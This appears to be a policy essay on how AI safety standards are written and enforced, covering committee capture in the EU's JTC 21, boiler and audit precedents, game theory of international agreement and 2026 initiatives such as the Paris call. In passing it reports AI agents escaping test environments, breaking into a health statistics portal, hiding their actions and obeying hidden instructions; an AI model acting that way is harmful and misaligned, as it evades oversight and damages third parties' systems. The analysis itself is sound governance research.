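A standard can make a bad test hard to avoid. If a law had required coding agents to pass SWE-bench Verified before hospitals could buy them, companies would have had to satisfy tests that reject correct solutions. Some would have trained their models to produce whatever the tests accepted. Similarly, if a regulator adopted AILuminate's rule on disclaimers, a company could comply by adding a warning to false medical advice.

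Waiting also has a downside. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out the gap in the definition of an incident in March 2026, and the US agencies filled it in October, after the accidents. A better definition might have helped the victims hear about the attacks sooner, though it would not have kept the agents inside their test environments. In a related argument about robots, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) support industry-led standards in *Embodied AI* because they can offer clarity until slower laws and international agreements arrive. They also want mandatory testing and certification.

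In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it prefers to develop good practice with companies first and use it to inform formal standards later. This is sensible for new techniques, such as detecting an agent that hides what it is doing. It would be too cautious for isolation, record-keeping and shutdown plans, which security engineers have understood for years and a committee could standardise now.

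Methods for testing agents are better suited to a provisional specification with an expiry date. The specification would need a rule for what happens if the test expires before anyone has agreed on a replacement. If companies could then release their agents untested, they would have a reason to delay the replacement. It would be safer to keep the old test compulsory but forbid companies from citing a pass as evidence of safety.

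## Who controls a standards body and why companies comply

A company with a reason to delay a new safety test may have employees on the committee that writes it. If the committee excluded those employees, it would lose people who know how the systems work, and companies might ignore the test. The dispute is whether a standards body can be independent of the companies it sets rules for and still get them to comply.

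### Who sits on the European committee

JTC 21, the committee that writes harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act, does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one for *Bias baked in* (2025). It compiled 143 names by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and adding people named in others' posts and a few from sources such as conference pages.

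| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The Observatory combines the first two groups and concludes that corporate interests hold 55 per cent of the places. Nearly a quarter of the company employees worked for American firms, including four each at Microsoft and IBM.

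The list relies on what people say about themselves, and the Observatory could not confirm every name. The method may well overcount consultants because they, unlike civil servants, use LinkedIn to find clients, though the Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the total number of members at over 200, so the list also missed more than a quarter of them.

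In that reply the Commission conceded that industry had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that a questionnaire within JTC 21 had shown that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot see how many experts answered or who counted as independent.

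Both sides may be right, depending on how the consultants are counted. If the 24 consultants on the Observatory's list count as independent, the corporate share falls from 55 to 38 per cent. Some probably are independent and others speak for a client, but they do not have to declare publicly which they are.

The national committees, which decide how each country votes in JTC 21, are sometimes more open. Two of the 89 members of the British AI committee came from civil society, and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch committee came from industry. Even these membership lists overstate participation. An officer of one national committee told the Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

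### What large companies have done with their seats

Counting seats shows who has a chance to influence a standard, but not who succeeds. A multinational can join the national committee of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

The best-documented contest was over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management system standard for AI. According to an expert who sat on both the ISO committee and its European counterpart, JTC 21, large American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt the standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also editing the European one. The expert objected that ISO's definition of risk would let a company balance human rights against profit.

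The companies lost, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. But the argument delayed the work by more than a year, and a company that dislikes binding standards may benefit from delay. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that the companies intended the delay, though the Observatory offers no proof.

An association of small firms leads the JTC 21 working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so large companies do not run everything in the committee. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. The Commission's power to refuse the finished text is a real obstacle to capture, and most standards committees have no outside reviewer with that power.

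### How unpaid work selects the members

Consumer groups can be scarce on a standards committee even when nobody excludes them, because taking part is expensive. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and national bodies charge membership fees. A company's employee attends on a salary and can claim the expenses back, while a charity has to use money and staff that it needs elsewhere.

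Newcomers also face delays and a heavy workload. One expert from a non-profit organisation waited nine months for access to the committee's documents. The representative of Europe's trade unions said that attending the meetings and combining her members' comments was a full-time job. Related drafts go through the ISO/IEC committee, where the European groups have no automatic seat. A former official of the consumer organisation BEUC estimated that following both committees would double the cost.

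Paywalls have a similar effect, because drafts often refer to finished standards and a volunteer may need to buy several of them to understand one clause.

Academics have a career reason not to fill the gap, since a month spent drafting a standard takes time away from the articles that win promotion. White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, argue that academics should take part much more. They point to a precedent for recognising work with science-policy organisations, which universities could extend to standards. Their university's AI network has supported membership of the Swedish committee.

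### Paying, balancing and disclosing

The EU already pays some outside groups to attend standards meetings. In an average year it gives €1.37 million to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to an environmental coalition, €366,000 to the trade unions and €1.65 million to the small firms' association. This money covers all standards, so only part of it goes to AI. It lets these groups argue their case to the people drafting the text, which probably matters more than objecting late. But they have no vote in JTC 21, and companies can outvote them in the national committees.

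Another remedy is to limit how many votes any one interest can hold. Under the rules of ANSI, the American national standards organisation, no single interest may normally fill more than a third of a committee that writes safety standards. Suppose an AI committee has ten developers, ten customers and ten others, and a standard needs 75 per cent approval. The developers cannot pass a weak standard alone, but eight of them can block a strong one. The limit is therefore better at stopping bad standards than at getting good ones passed. It would also be hard to introduce in JTC 21, where countries cast the votes.

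Disclosure would be cheaper. The Observatory, whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, wants JTC 21 to publish its minutes, its experts' employers and its consultants' clients. It suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

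That is a good reason not to copy the whole rulebook, but it is not an argument against disclosure, because a member can declare an interest and keep their seat. IEEE already requires people who work on its standards to say who employs them or pays for their participation. The Commission also says that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards. This may be true of drafts, but publishing a list of employers seems less likely to reduce sales.

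The law on access to standards committees' minutes and lists of participants is unsettled. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, points out that the 2024 court ruling on access to finished standards did not cover these records. Disclosure should probably come before the other remedies, since a committee cannot balance the interests represented on it without knowing who pays its consultants.

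None of these measures changes where a standards body gets its money. A body that depends on membership fees has to keep its members happy, and one that sells documents has a reason to restrict access to them. A compulsory levy would avoid both problems, but only a government can impose one.

### How an engineers' code became law

Steam boilers show how a private document can come to bind an industry. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* cites an insurer's records of 170 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded that year. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives a figure of 159 explosions for 1880 and more than 2,000 for the society's first decade.

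On 10 March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Massachusetts responded by creating a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, as ASME's *140 Years and Counting* recounts. Other states wrote their own rules, and manufacturers had to meet each state's rules separately. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen a boiler with 22 official stamps.

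ASME set up a committee in 1911 to write a single boiler code. Brennan lists eight members: the chairman, an insurance engineer, two professors, a mechanical engineer, a steel producer and two boiler manufacturers. Three of the eight came from industries that would have to follow the code. Some manufacturers still opposed its limits on pressure, and a Philadelphia engineer in the trade accused ASME of underhand dealing. The code appeared in 1915.

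California was one of the states that made the ASME boiler code law. In *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, Cook, a safety engineer for the state, describes how its Industrial Accident Commission formed committees of boiler makers, users, insurers, trade unionists and officials. After public hearings, the commission made the code binding on new boilers from 1 January 1917. It printed the whole text in its safety orders, so nobody had to buy the code from ASME.

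California's largest boiler manufacturer built more boilers in the next three years than in the previous ten, and 30 per cent more cheaply, even though western manufacturers had feared losing their market to eastern rivals. Wartime demand may have helped, but a common code also lets a factory make one design for many states.

Insurers did much of the boiler inspection. California accepted their inspections in place of its own if their inspectors held a state certificate of competence, and insurers had to report any policy they cancelled. Fitch says in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (about 1916) that inspection took about half of the insurers' premium income. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 as dangerous. Insurers had good reason to inspect carefully because they paid for the explosions their inspectors failed to prevent, whereas a certifier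 hired by a company has no such stake.

In 1919 the chief inspectors of several states and cities founded a national board to apply the code in the same way everywhere. Most American states and Canadian provinces eventually wrote the code into law.

### How much the rules achieved

The code may not be the only reason boilers became safe, because materials and designs improved in the same period. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a draft paper by Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), reports an earlier drop in explosions on steamboats on America's western rivers, from 0.08 per million person-miles in 1825 to under 0.006 in 1851, when regulation was still very weak.

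Congress had passed a first safety law in 1838. It required inspections but did not say what inspectors should look for, and their only pay was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no measurable effect. A second law, in 1852, created a government inspection service and required boilers to be tested yearly with water at one and a half times their working pressure. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per mile averaged about 60 per cent less than expected from the earlier trend.

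The 1852 law may not explain all of the improvement, because the use of a new pump that kept boilers full while boats were docked had spread shortly before. Two laws are also a small sample. Still, the contrast suggests that inspections do more good when the inspector has a definite test to apply and is not paid by the owner.

### How American auditors lost control of their standards

Until 2002 the accounting profession wrote the standards for auditing American public companies, and the large firms reviewed each other's work. The profession also paid for the board that oversaw this system. In 2000 the profession refused to pay for a special review of whether firms were independent of their clients.

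Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron that year, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed in December 2001. Weeks later, Andersen published its rival Deloitte's favourable review of its auditing.

After another large fraud, at the telecommunications company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and had the SEC, the federal securities regulator, appoint its five members. Exactly two members must be current or former certified accountants. A levy on public companies, rather than on audit firms, funded the board. A firm must register with the board to audit a public company, and the board can inspect it, fine it or end its registration.

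In 2003 the board adopted the profession's existing standards as a temporary measure, then revised them over many years. It could therefore use the profession's knowledge without giving the profession control over the standards. Manheim and colleagues see another lesson for AI in financial auditing, where outside auditors get wide access to a company's records without making its secrets public.

The new system has also had failures. Former board employees who had moved to the audit firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and the SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. In 46 per cent of the audits that the board inspected in 2023, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The board picks risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, but inspections clearly do not ensure full compliance.

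The board can make decisions that audit firms dislike because the firms cannot leave without giving up their public clients. The industry body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found would have no such power over its members.

### Whether voluntary certificates improve results

Environmental management offers better evidence on voluntary standards, because many sites are certified to ISO 14001 and pollution is easy to measure. The main difficulty is that companies that already pollute less may be more likely to seek a certificate. If so, a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would overstate the standard's effect.

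Philippe Barla (2007) used monthly data from 37 pulp and paper mills in Quebec, covering 1997 to 2003, to compare each mill before and after certification. One measure of water pollution fell by about 9 per cent, but two others did not improve. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied about 3,700 American facilities, using a statistical model to account for the kinds of facility that seek certification, and found that certified facilities complied better with air pollution law.

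Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel found a larger effect in a 2024 study of OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard. American workplaces that sought certification were already safer than others. After allowing for this, the researchers found that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20 per cent.

These worthwhile gains suggest that a management system does more than produce paperwork. But they concern harms that happen often enough for managers to notice and correct. An AI company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might similarly reduce how many wrong invoices its agent pays. The studies offer little evidence on whether its management system would prevent a disaster that has never happened before.

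Who pays the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement. The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of payment alone is unknown. Even so, the result is a strong argument against letting AI companies choose their own auditors, as they may under the White House Accord.

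### Which conditions exist for AI

Boilers and company audits had several things in common that AI has only in part.

| Condition | Boilers | Company audits | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible accidents | Explosions in factories | Bankruptcies that ruined investors | Break-ins by agents are visible; unfair rejections of job applicants mostly are not |
| Insurers | Inspected boilers and paid for explosions | A minor role | A few specialist policies, while some insurers exclude AI |
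| Inspectors | From states, cities and insurers | Employees of the oversight board | Government institutes, often by the company's invitation |
| Legal adoption | State laws | A federal law | One harmonised standard in the EU; a few American state laws |
| Power to exclude | A state could forbid the use of a boiler | A firm can lose the right to audit public companies | Delayed in the EU for high-risk systems; only proposed in US federal law |

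Insurance is the most interesting gap because insurers could fill it without a new law. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has offered cover for AI agents since 2025, along with an audit against a standard it helped to write. Similarly, the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler wrote its own specifications for boilers in 1888, and the manufacturers' association adopted them a year later.

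Other insurers have moved away from the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims over generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion gives a company some reason to be careful because the company must bear the loss itself, but it does not lead to an inspection of the system.

The caution is understandable because AI insurers have few past losses from which to calculate a premium, whereas boiler insurers had decades of records. If 10,000 companies pay their invoices with agents built on the same model, a single fault could also produce claims from all of them in the same week. Even the rare plant-destroying explosion that worried Fitch affects only one neighbourhood. An AI insurer would have to limit how many of its customers relied on one model, or persuade another insurer or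 a government to share the loss.

Insurers would also need access. A boiler's owner could shut it down and let an inspector climb inside, but a company that rents a model cannot let its insurer examine how the developer trained it. The insurer would have to obtain that right from the developer.

Laws requiring AI audits have begun to appear, and the earliest evidence is discouraging. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to have it audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

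Illinois's independent audits of large AI developers do not start until 2028, so the state has time to avoid the same problem. It could require these developers to register, as audit firms must with the oversight board, so that officials would know whose report was missing.

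## Why countries struggle to agree on AI standards

Illinois can make AI developers register if they do business there, but it cannot send officials to inspect a laboratory in Shanghai. AI developed in one country can still cause harm in another, as when an American company's agent broke into Australia's health statistics portal. Many people therefore want one set of AI safety standards for the whole world. Others expect agreement only among groups of friendly countries. How widely countries can agree depends partly on what they would have to give up to follow a standard.

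### Choosing a plug and cutting a test

Suppose two countries are choosing a message format for AI agents. As with electric plugs, either format works as long as both countries use the same one. The first number in each cell of the table is country A's benefit, and the second is country B's.

| | B chooses format 1 | B chooses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses format 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses format 2** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

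Once both countries use format 1, a country that switches alone sees its benefit drop from 3 to 0, so neither will switch. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. The countries may still disagree about which format to choose. If A's companies owned patents on format 1, A might get 4 and B 2 under that format, and the reverse under the other. But even the country that lost the argument would prefer 2 to nothing, so it would comply with the decision.

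Countries can also try to agree on a standard too late. The IEC published a standard for a common household plug in 1986, when most countries had already installed millions of sockets, and only Brazil and South Africa have adopted versions of it.

Now suppose each country has a company with a powerful new model, and proper safety tests would delay its release by six months.

| | B tests | B releases early |
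|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases early** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by releasing early and 3 by testing. If B releases early, A gets 2 by releasing early and 1 by testing. A therefore does better by releasing early whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both release early and get 2, when they could have got 3 each by testing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a signed promise to test does not change the payoffs.

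A penalty can deter early release only if somebody can detect it. Releasing early gains A one point in either column, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must be more than one point. A penalty of 2 points works if inspectors catch more than half of all cheats, and a penalty of 5 points works if they catch more than a fifth.

A might also keep its promise because it fears B would stop testing next time. With these numbers, cheating gains A one point now but loses it one point in every later round, so it is a bad choice for a patient government. But B can retaliate only if it notices the cheating. The threat also won't deter A if A expects its early release to give it a lead that B can never close.

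The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal applied this distinction to standards in *International 'Standards' and International Governance* (2001). They argued that private bodies can often solve coordination problems, because users have their own reasons to follow the standard. Governments usually have to be involved when one party's conduct harms others, as with pollution. Cihon's division between network standards and enforced standards is much the same.

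The second table assumes that releasing a model early benefits a country. If A's government came to believe that an untested model might attack A's own hospitals, the 4 could fall to 2. A would then prefer to test as long as B did, and would need reassurance that B was testing more than a threat of punishment. Rivals therefore have a reason to share evidence about the dangers even when neither can punish the other.

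### Sorting AI standards

Few AI standards fit one description perfectly, but most lean one way.

| Standard or rule | Kind of problem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms (ISO/IEC 22989) | Coordination | Nobody gains much by using a word differently |
| Message formats for agents | Coordination | An agent that can't communicate with others is worth less |
| Methods for testing generative AI (the proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8) | Mostly coordination | Companies save money by testing once, though each prefers a method that suits its own models |
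| AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001) | Mostly coordination | A certificate is worth more if foreign customers accept it |
| Incident reports | Both | Everyone learns from other people's reports, but nobody enjoys filing their own |
| Isolation of dangerous tests | Mostly prisoner's dilemma | The tester bears the cost, and outsiders bear much of the harm |
| A test that can block a release | Prisoner's dilemma | A company that skips it reaches customers first |
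| Human approval of military strikes | Prisoner's dilemma | The side that removes the human may fire first |

The ISO/IEC committee has worked mainly on the subjects in the upper half of the table, so its record is good evidence that American, Chinese and European experts can agree on words and methods. It is weak evidence that their governments would accept a limit on what their companies may release.

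### Huawei in the room

Rivalry can prevent countries from agreeing on standards even when coordination should be easy. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, an early step in the tightening of export controls that InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) traces. American firms then needed a licence to give Huawei many kinds of technology. It was unclear whether explaining an idea at a standards meeting attended by Huawei staff counted as giving the company technology.

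IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then lifted the ban within days after the US Commerce Department clarified its export rules. Because of the same rules, some American companies told their engineers to say little at standards meetings or to stay away. Huawei's engineers kept attending, so rules meant to weaken the company gave it a larger role in discussions about technologies such as 5G.

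In June 2020 the department allowed American firms to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work. The permission did not cover other companies on the department's restricted list, which by then included several Chinese AI firms, among them SenseTime and iFlytek. An American expert could still be on an AI committee with one of their employees. The department extended the permission to everyone on the list in September 2022, more than three years after the problem began.

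The rivalry has not eased since. The United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology days before the two presidents met in November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder to discuss.

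### Values, secrets and suspicion

Countries also disagree about what AI standards are for. At a February 2025 summit in Paris, 61 countries, including China, Germany, France and India, signed a declaration on AI, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. The United States and Britain refused, so the split did not follow the usual alliances. Vice President JD Vance wanted international rules that would foster AI rather than strangle it, and Britain cited national security and concerns about global governance, according to VOV World's *US, UK refuse to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.

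Countries with different values can sometimes agree on a testing method. No European regulator would copy the political censorship in China's chatbot requirements. But China and Europe could agree on how to sample a chatbot's answers and report the margin of error, while each wrote its own questions.

Secrecy does more damage to testing because it gives other countries a reason to doubt the results. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spy agency, had planted a weakness in a random number generator that NIST and ISO had standardised. The NSA later offered ISO two new encryption methods for small devices, called Simon and Speck. Experts from allied countries, including Germany and Japan, suspected that the NSA wanted them adopted because it knew how to break them. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions, but in 2018 the ISO committee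 dropped the rest.

AI testers who keep their questions secret face a similar difficulty, because a Chinese company that fails a secret American test cannot tell whether the test was fair. Both governments could trust the questions more if experts from a third country held them.

Strict standards can also look like protectionism to countries with less capacity to meet them. In 2001 Tsunehiro Otsuki, John Wilson and Mirvat Sewadeh estimated that Europe's limits on aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, would cost African food exporters $670 million a year compared with the international standard, while preventing about 1.4 deaths a year per billion people. In 2012 Bo Xiong and John Beghin examined actual groundnut exports and found no significant effect, so the earlier estimate may have been exaggerated. But a Kenyan start-up that has to send its software to a foreign laboratory might still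 reasonably ask whether the test is there to protect customers or to shield competitors from competition.

Capacity is uneven among richer countries too. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that gaps were particularly evident in emergency response and in sharing information about risks across borders. A country that cannot investigate its own incidents has little information to share with others.

### Choosing a friendlier committee

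A government that expects to lose in one standards body can take its proposal to another. In 2019 Huawei, backed by Chinese telecommunications companies and the Chinese government, proposed New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocol. Engineers normally settle such questions in the Internet Engineering Task Force, where anyone may take part and states have no votes. Huawei went instead to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where states are the members. Critics feared the design would make it easier for governments to control traffic. The task force and several Western governments objected, and the ITU did not adopt the plan.

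Western governments also have preferred forums. The United States usually favours industry-led bodies, and the EU favours its own standards organisations. Having several forums can improve standards if one body copies a good idea from another, but it becomes a problem when every government can find a body that approves what it was already doing.

### What trade law encourages

The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base product rules on suitable international standards. If a rule follows such a standard and serves a legitimate aim, other members must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, though they may try to prove otherwise. If a rule departs from the standard and could significantly affect trade, the government must usually show other members a draft and consider their comments, though it may skip this step in an emergency.

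These duties have had some effect. In 2002 Peru won a case against the EU over a rule that let sellers use the name "sardines" for only one species of fish. An international food standard allowed Peru's species to be sold under that name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines".

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on international standards, but with wide exceptions. A government may set aside a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as national security, health or preventing deception. In the sardines case, the appeal judges ruled that the complaining country had to show that the international standard would have achieved the other side's aims. The WTO's code for standards bodies has a similar duty and exception. A country that objected to Europe's preference for EN 18286 over ISO/IEC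 42001 would therefore probably have to show that ISO/IEC 42001 does what the AI Act requires.

The agreement also excludes services, and a chatbot that customers use over the internet may well count as one. It doesn't cover the specifications governments write for their own purchases either, so armies can set their own requirements for the AI they buy.

Another WTO ruling, from 2012, matters for groups that want to write AI standards by themselves. The appeal judges decided that the group behind an agreement on protecting dolphins from tuna fishing was not open enough to produce an international standard in the WTO's sense, because new countries could join only by invitation. A NATO standard would probably fail to qualify for the same reason, since NATO's membership is closed.

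Enforcement has weakened since these cases. The WTO's appeal body stopped working in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a case can now avoid a final ruling by appealing, because no one can hear the appeal. The EU and China have agreed to use a substitute, but the United States has not.

### Four attempts

Governments have started several projects that could lead to common AI standards. None of them includes all the countries and companies that matter most.

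| Attempt | Who takes part | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024 | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | China and most developing countries |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, signed on 16 July 2026 | China and 28 other countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia | The US and the EU, judging by the founders named in news reports |
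| US–China dialogue, agreed in September 2026 | The US and China | Everyone else |
| Paris call for AI safety and security, 9 November 2026 | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, with ten companies | The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta |

The Paris call, also published as the Paris Declaration, is the most ambitious on paper. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and a few civil society groups such as SaferAI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. BetaKit reported that the companies also agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong.

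Several of these promises concern prisoner's dilemmas, in which each country can gain by breaking its word while others keep theirs, but the call has no inspectors. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's announcement, but it did find a plan to put non-sensitive test results in a public directory. The directory could be the most useful part, because a missing result would be easy to notice. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but neither is listed as a signatory. Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

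The dialogue between the United States and China includes the two countries that could do most to spoil an agreement, but almost nothing else about it is settled. The presidents agreed in May 2026 to start talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they added a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The White House named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, so the two governments had not fully agreed on what to call the subject.

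US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US-China talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Test methods would be a sensible place to start, since they are mostly a coordination problem. The planned channel for reporting AI incidents needs more work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

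If an American AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's computers, read nothing and left, the company responsible might not report the incident, because no federal law requires it to. If the company did report it, American officials would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to mention to China, knowing that a warning would reveal what the agent could do. Triolo thinks the channel between the two countries will last only if both can protect sensitive information.

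Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check that it is kept. This would be very hard, because a weapon that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that does not. Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards for AI. When an interviewer asked what these would be, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

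China's World AI Cooperation Organization appeals to a different group of countries. Its founding agreement promises AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The named founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). The organization is outside the UN system, though the UN secretary-general attended the signing. At the conference that followed, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

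The training could affect standards more than the agreement's general aims do, because officials who learn to test AI with Chinese methods will probably find Chinese standards easier to adopt. But the organisation has not announced any standards of its own, so it is too early to call it a rival to ISO.

The network of safety institutes has done the most practical work. It grew out of a statement from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The governments that signed it intended to make their technical methods compatible and to share evaluations or create them jointly. The institutes have since run several joint tests. One in 2025 tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that people still had to check the work of automatic judges.

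In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The word "safety" is no longer in the name, but the new name fairly describes the institutes' role, since they can take measurements together but have no power to stop a release. Zeng works at an institute in Beijing that studies AI safety, but China was not among the network's founders.

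### A treaty, shared test results or a club

Countries may agree on common terms and test methods well before they agree on limits on what companies can release. People who want to go further have three main options, which could be combined.

The most demanding option is a treaty with a single body to enforce it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a treaty covering every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management, and a network of safety institutes could pause development if the risk were unacceptable. A computing threshold is convenient because few companies make the most advanced chips.

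This design has the verification and penalties needed in a prisoner's dilemma, but its supporters disagree on where to set the computing threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations in proposals for international agreements, a 10,000-fold range. Treaty members would also have to keep lowering the threshold, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Under one proposal, members would review it every year, while other researchers suggest every couple of months.

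Members would also have to settle who bears the burden of proof. Righetti, a researcher discussed by Scholefield and colleagues, wants tests that would convince politicians that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil, who have proposed a treaty, would make the developer show that its model is safe. Britain's AI institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe, so Miotti and Wasil's rule might delay most advanced models, while Righetti's would let most models go ahead. The United States and China would probably reject such a treaty for now. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

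Mutual recognition requires much less agreement, because countries keep their own laws but accept each other's test results. If a laboratory in London found that an agent obeyed hidden instructions in 3 trials out of 200, its maker would not have to repeat the test in Tokyo, though Japan could still decide that 3 was too many.

In 1998, the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany agreed to recognise each other's security certificates for computer products. Laboratories test the products against a standard called the Common Criteria, which ISO and IEC also publish. About 30 countries now take part. Some issue certificates and others only accept them, so a country without its own laboratories can still benefit. China and Russia do not belong. Since 2014, members have mostly limited automatic recognition to the less demanding levels of testing, partly to make results easier to compare.

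AI test results are hard to compare, as METR's widely different estimates for a single model showed. Under mutual recognition, companies would also look for the most lenient laboratory, since its result would count everywhere. The institutes could reduce this risk by retesting a sample of each other's models, which their joint exercises have already prepared them to do. Mutual recognition would not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because a country that required no tests would have nothing to recognise.

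A club of willing states can deal with that if membership is worth having. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with non-members. They gave poorer members ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help. China joined in 1991, India in 1992, and eventually every UN member did. In the second table, the trade restrictions reduced the 4 that a country could gain by staying out, and the money raised the 3 it could get by cooperating.

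The United States, a major producer of these chemicals, supported the protocol from the start, and its companies were developing substitutes. By contrast, an AI club that grew out of the Paris call would begin without either of the leading AI powers. It would still have some influence over American companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the call and want to sell in Europe. Three of the six states belong to the EU, which will be able to keep high-risk products off its market once the postponed rules apply. If the EU gave faster approval to models with published test results from a recognised laboratory, companies would have a commercial reason to have their models tested, whatever their governments thought of the Paris call.
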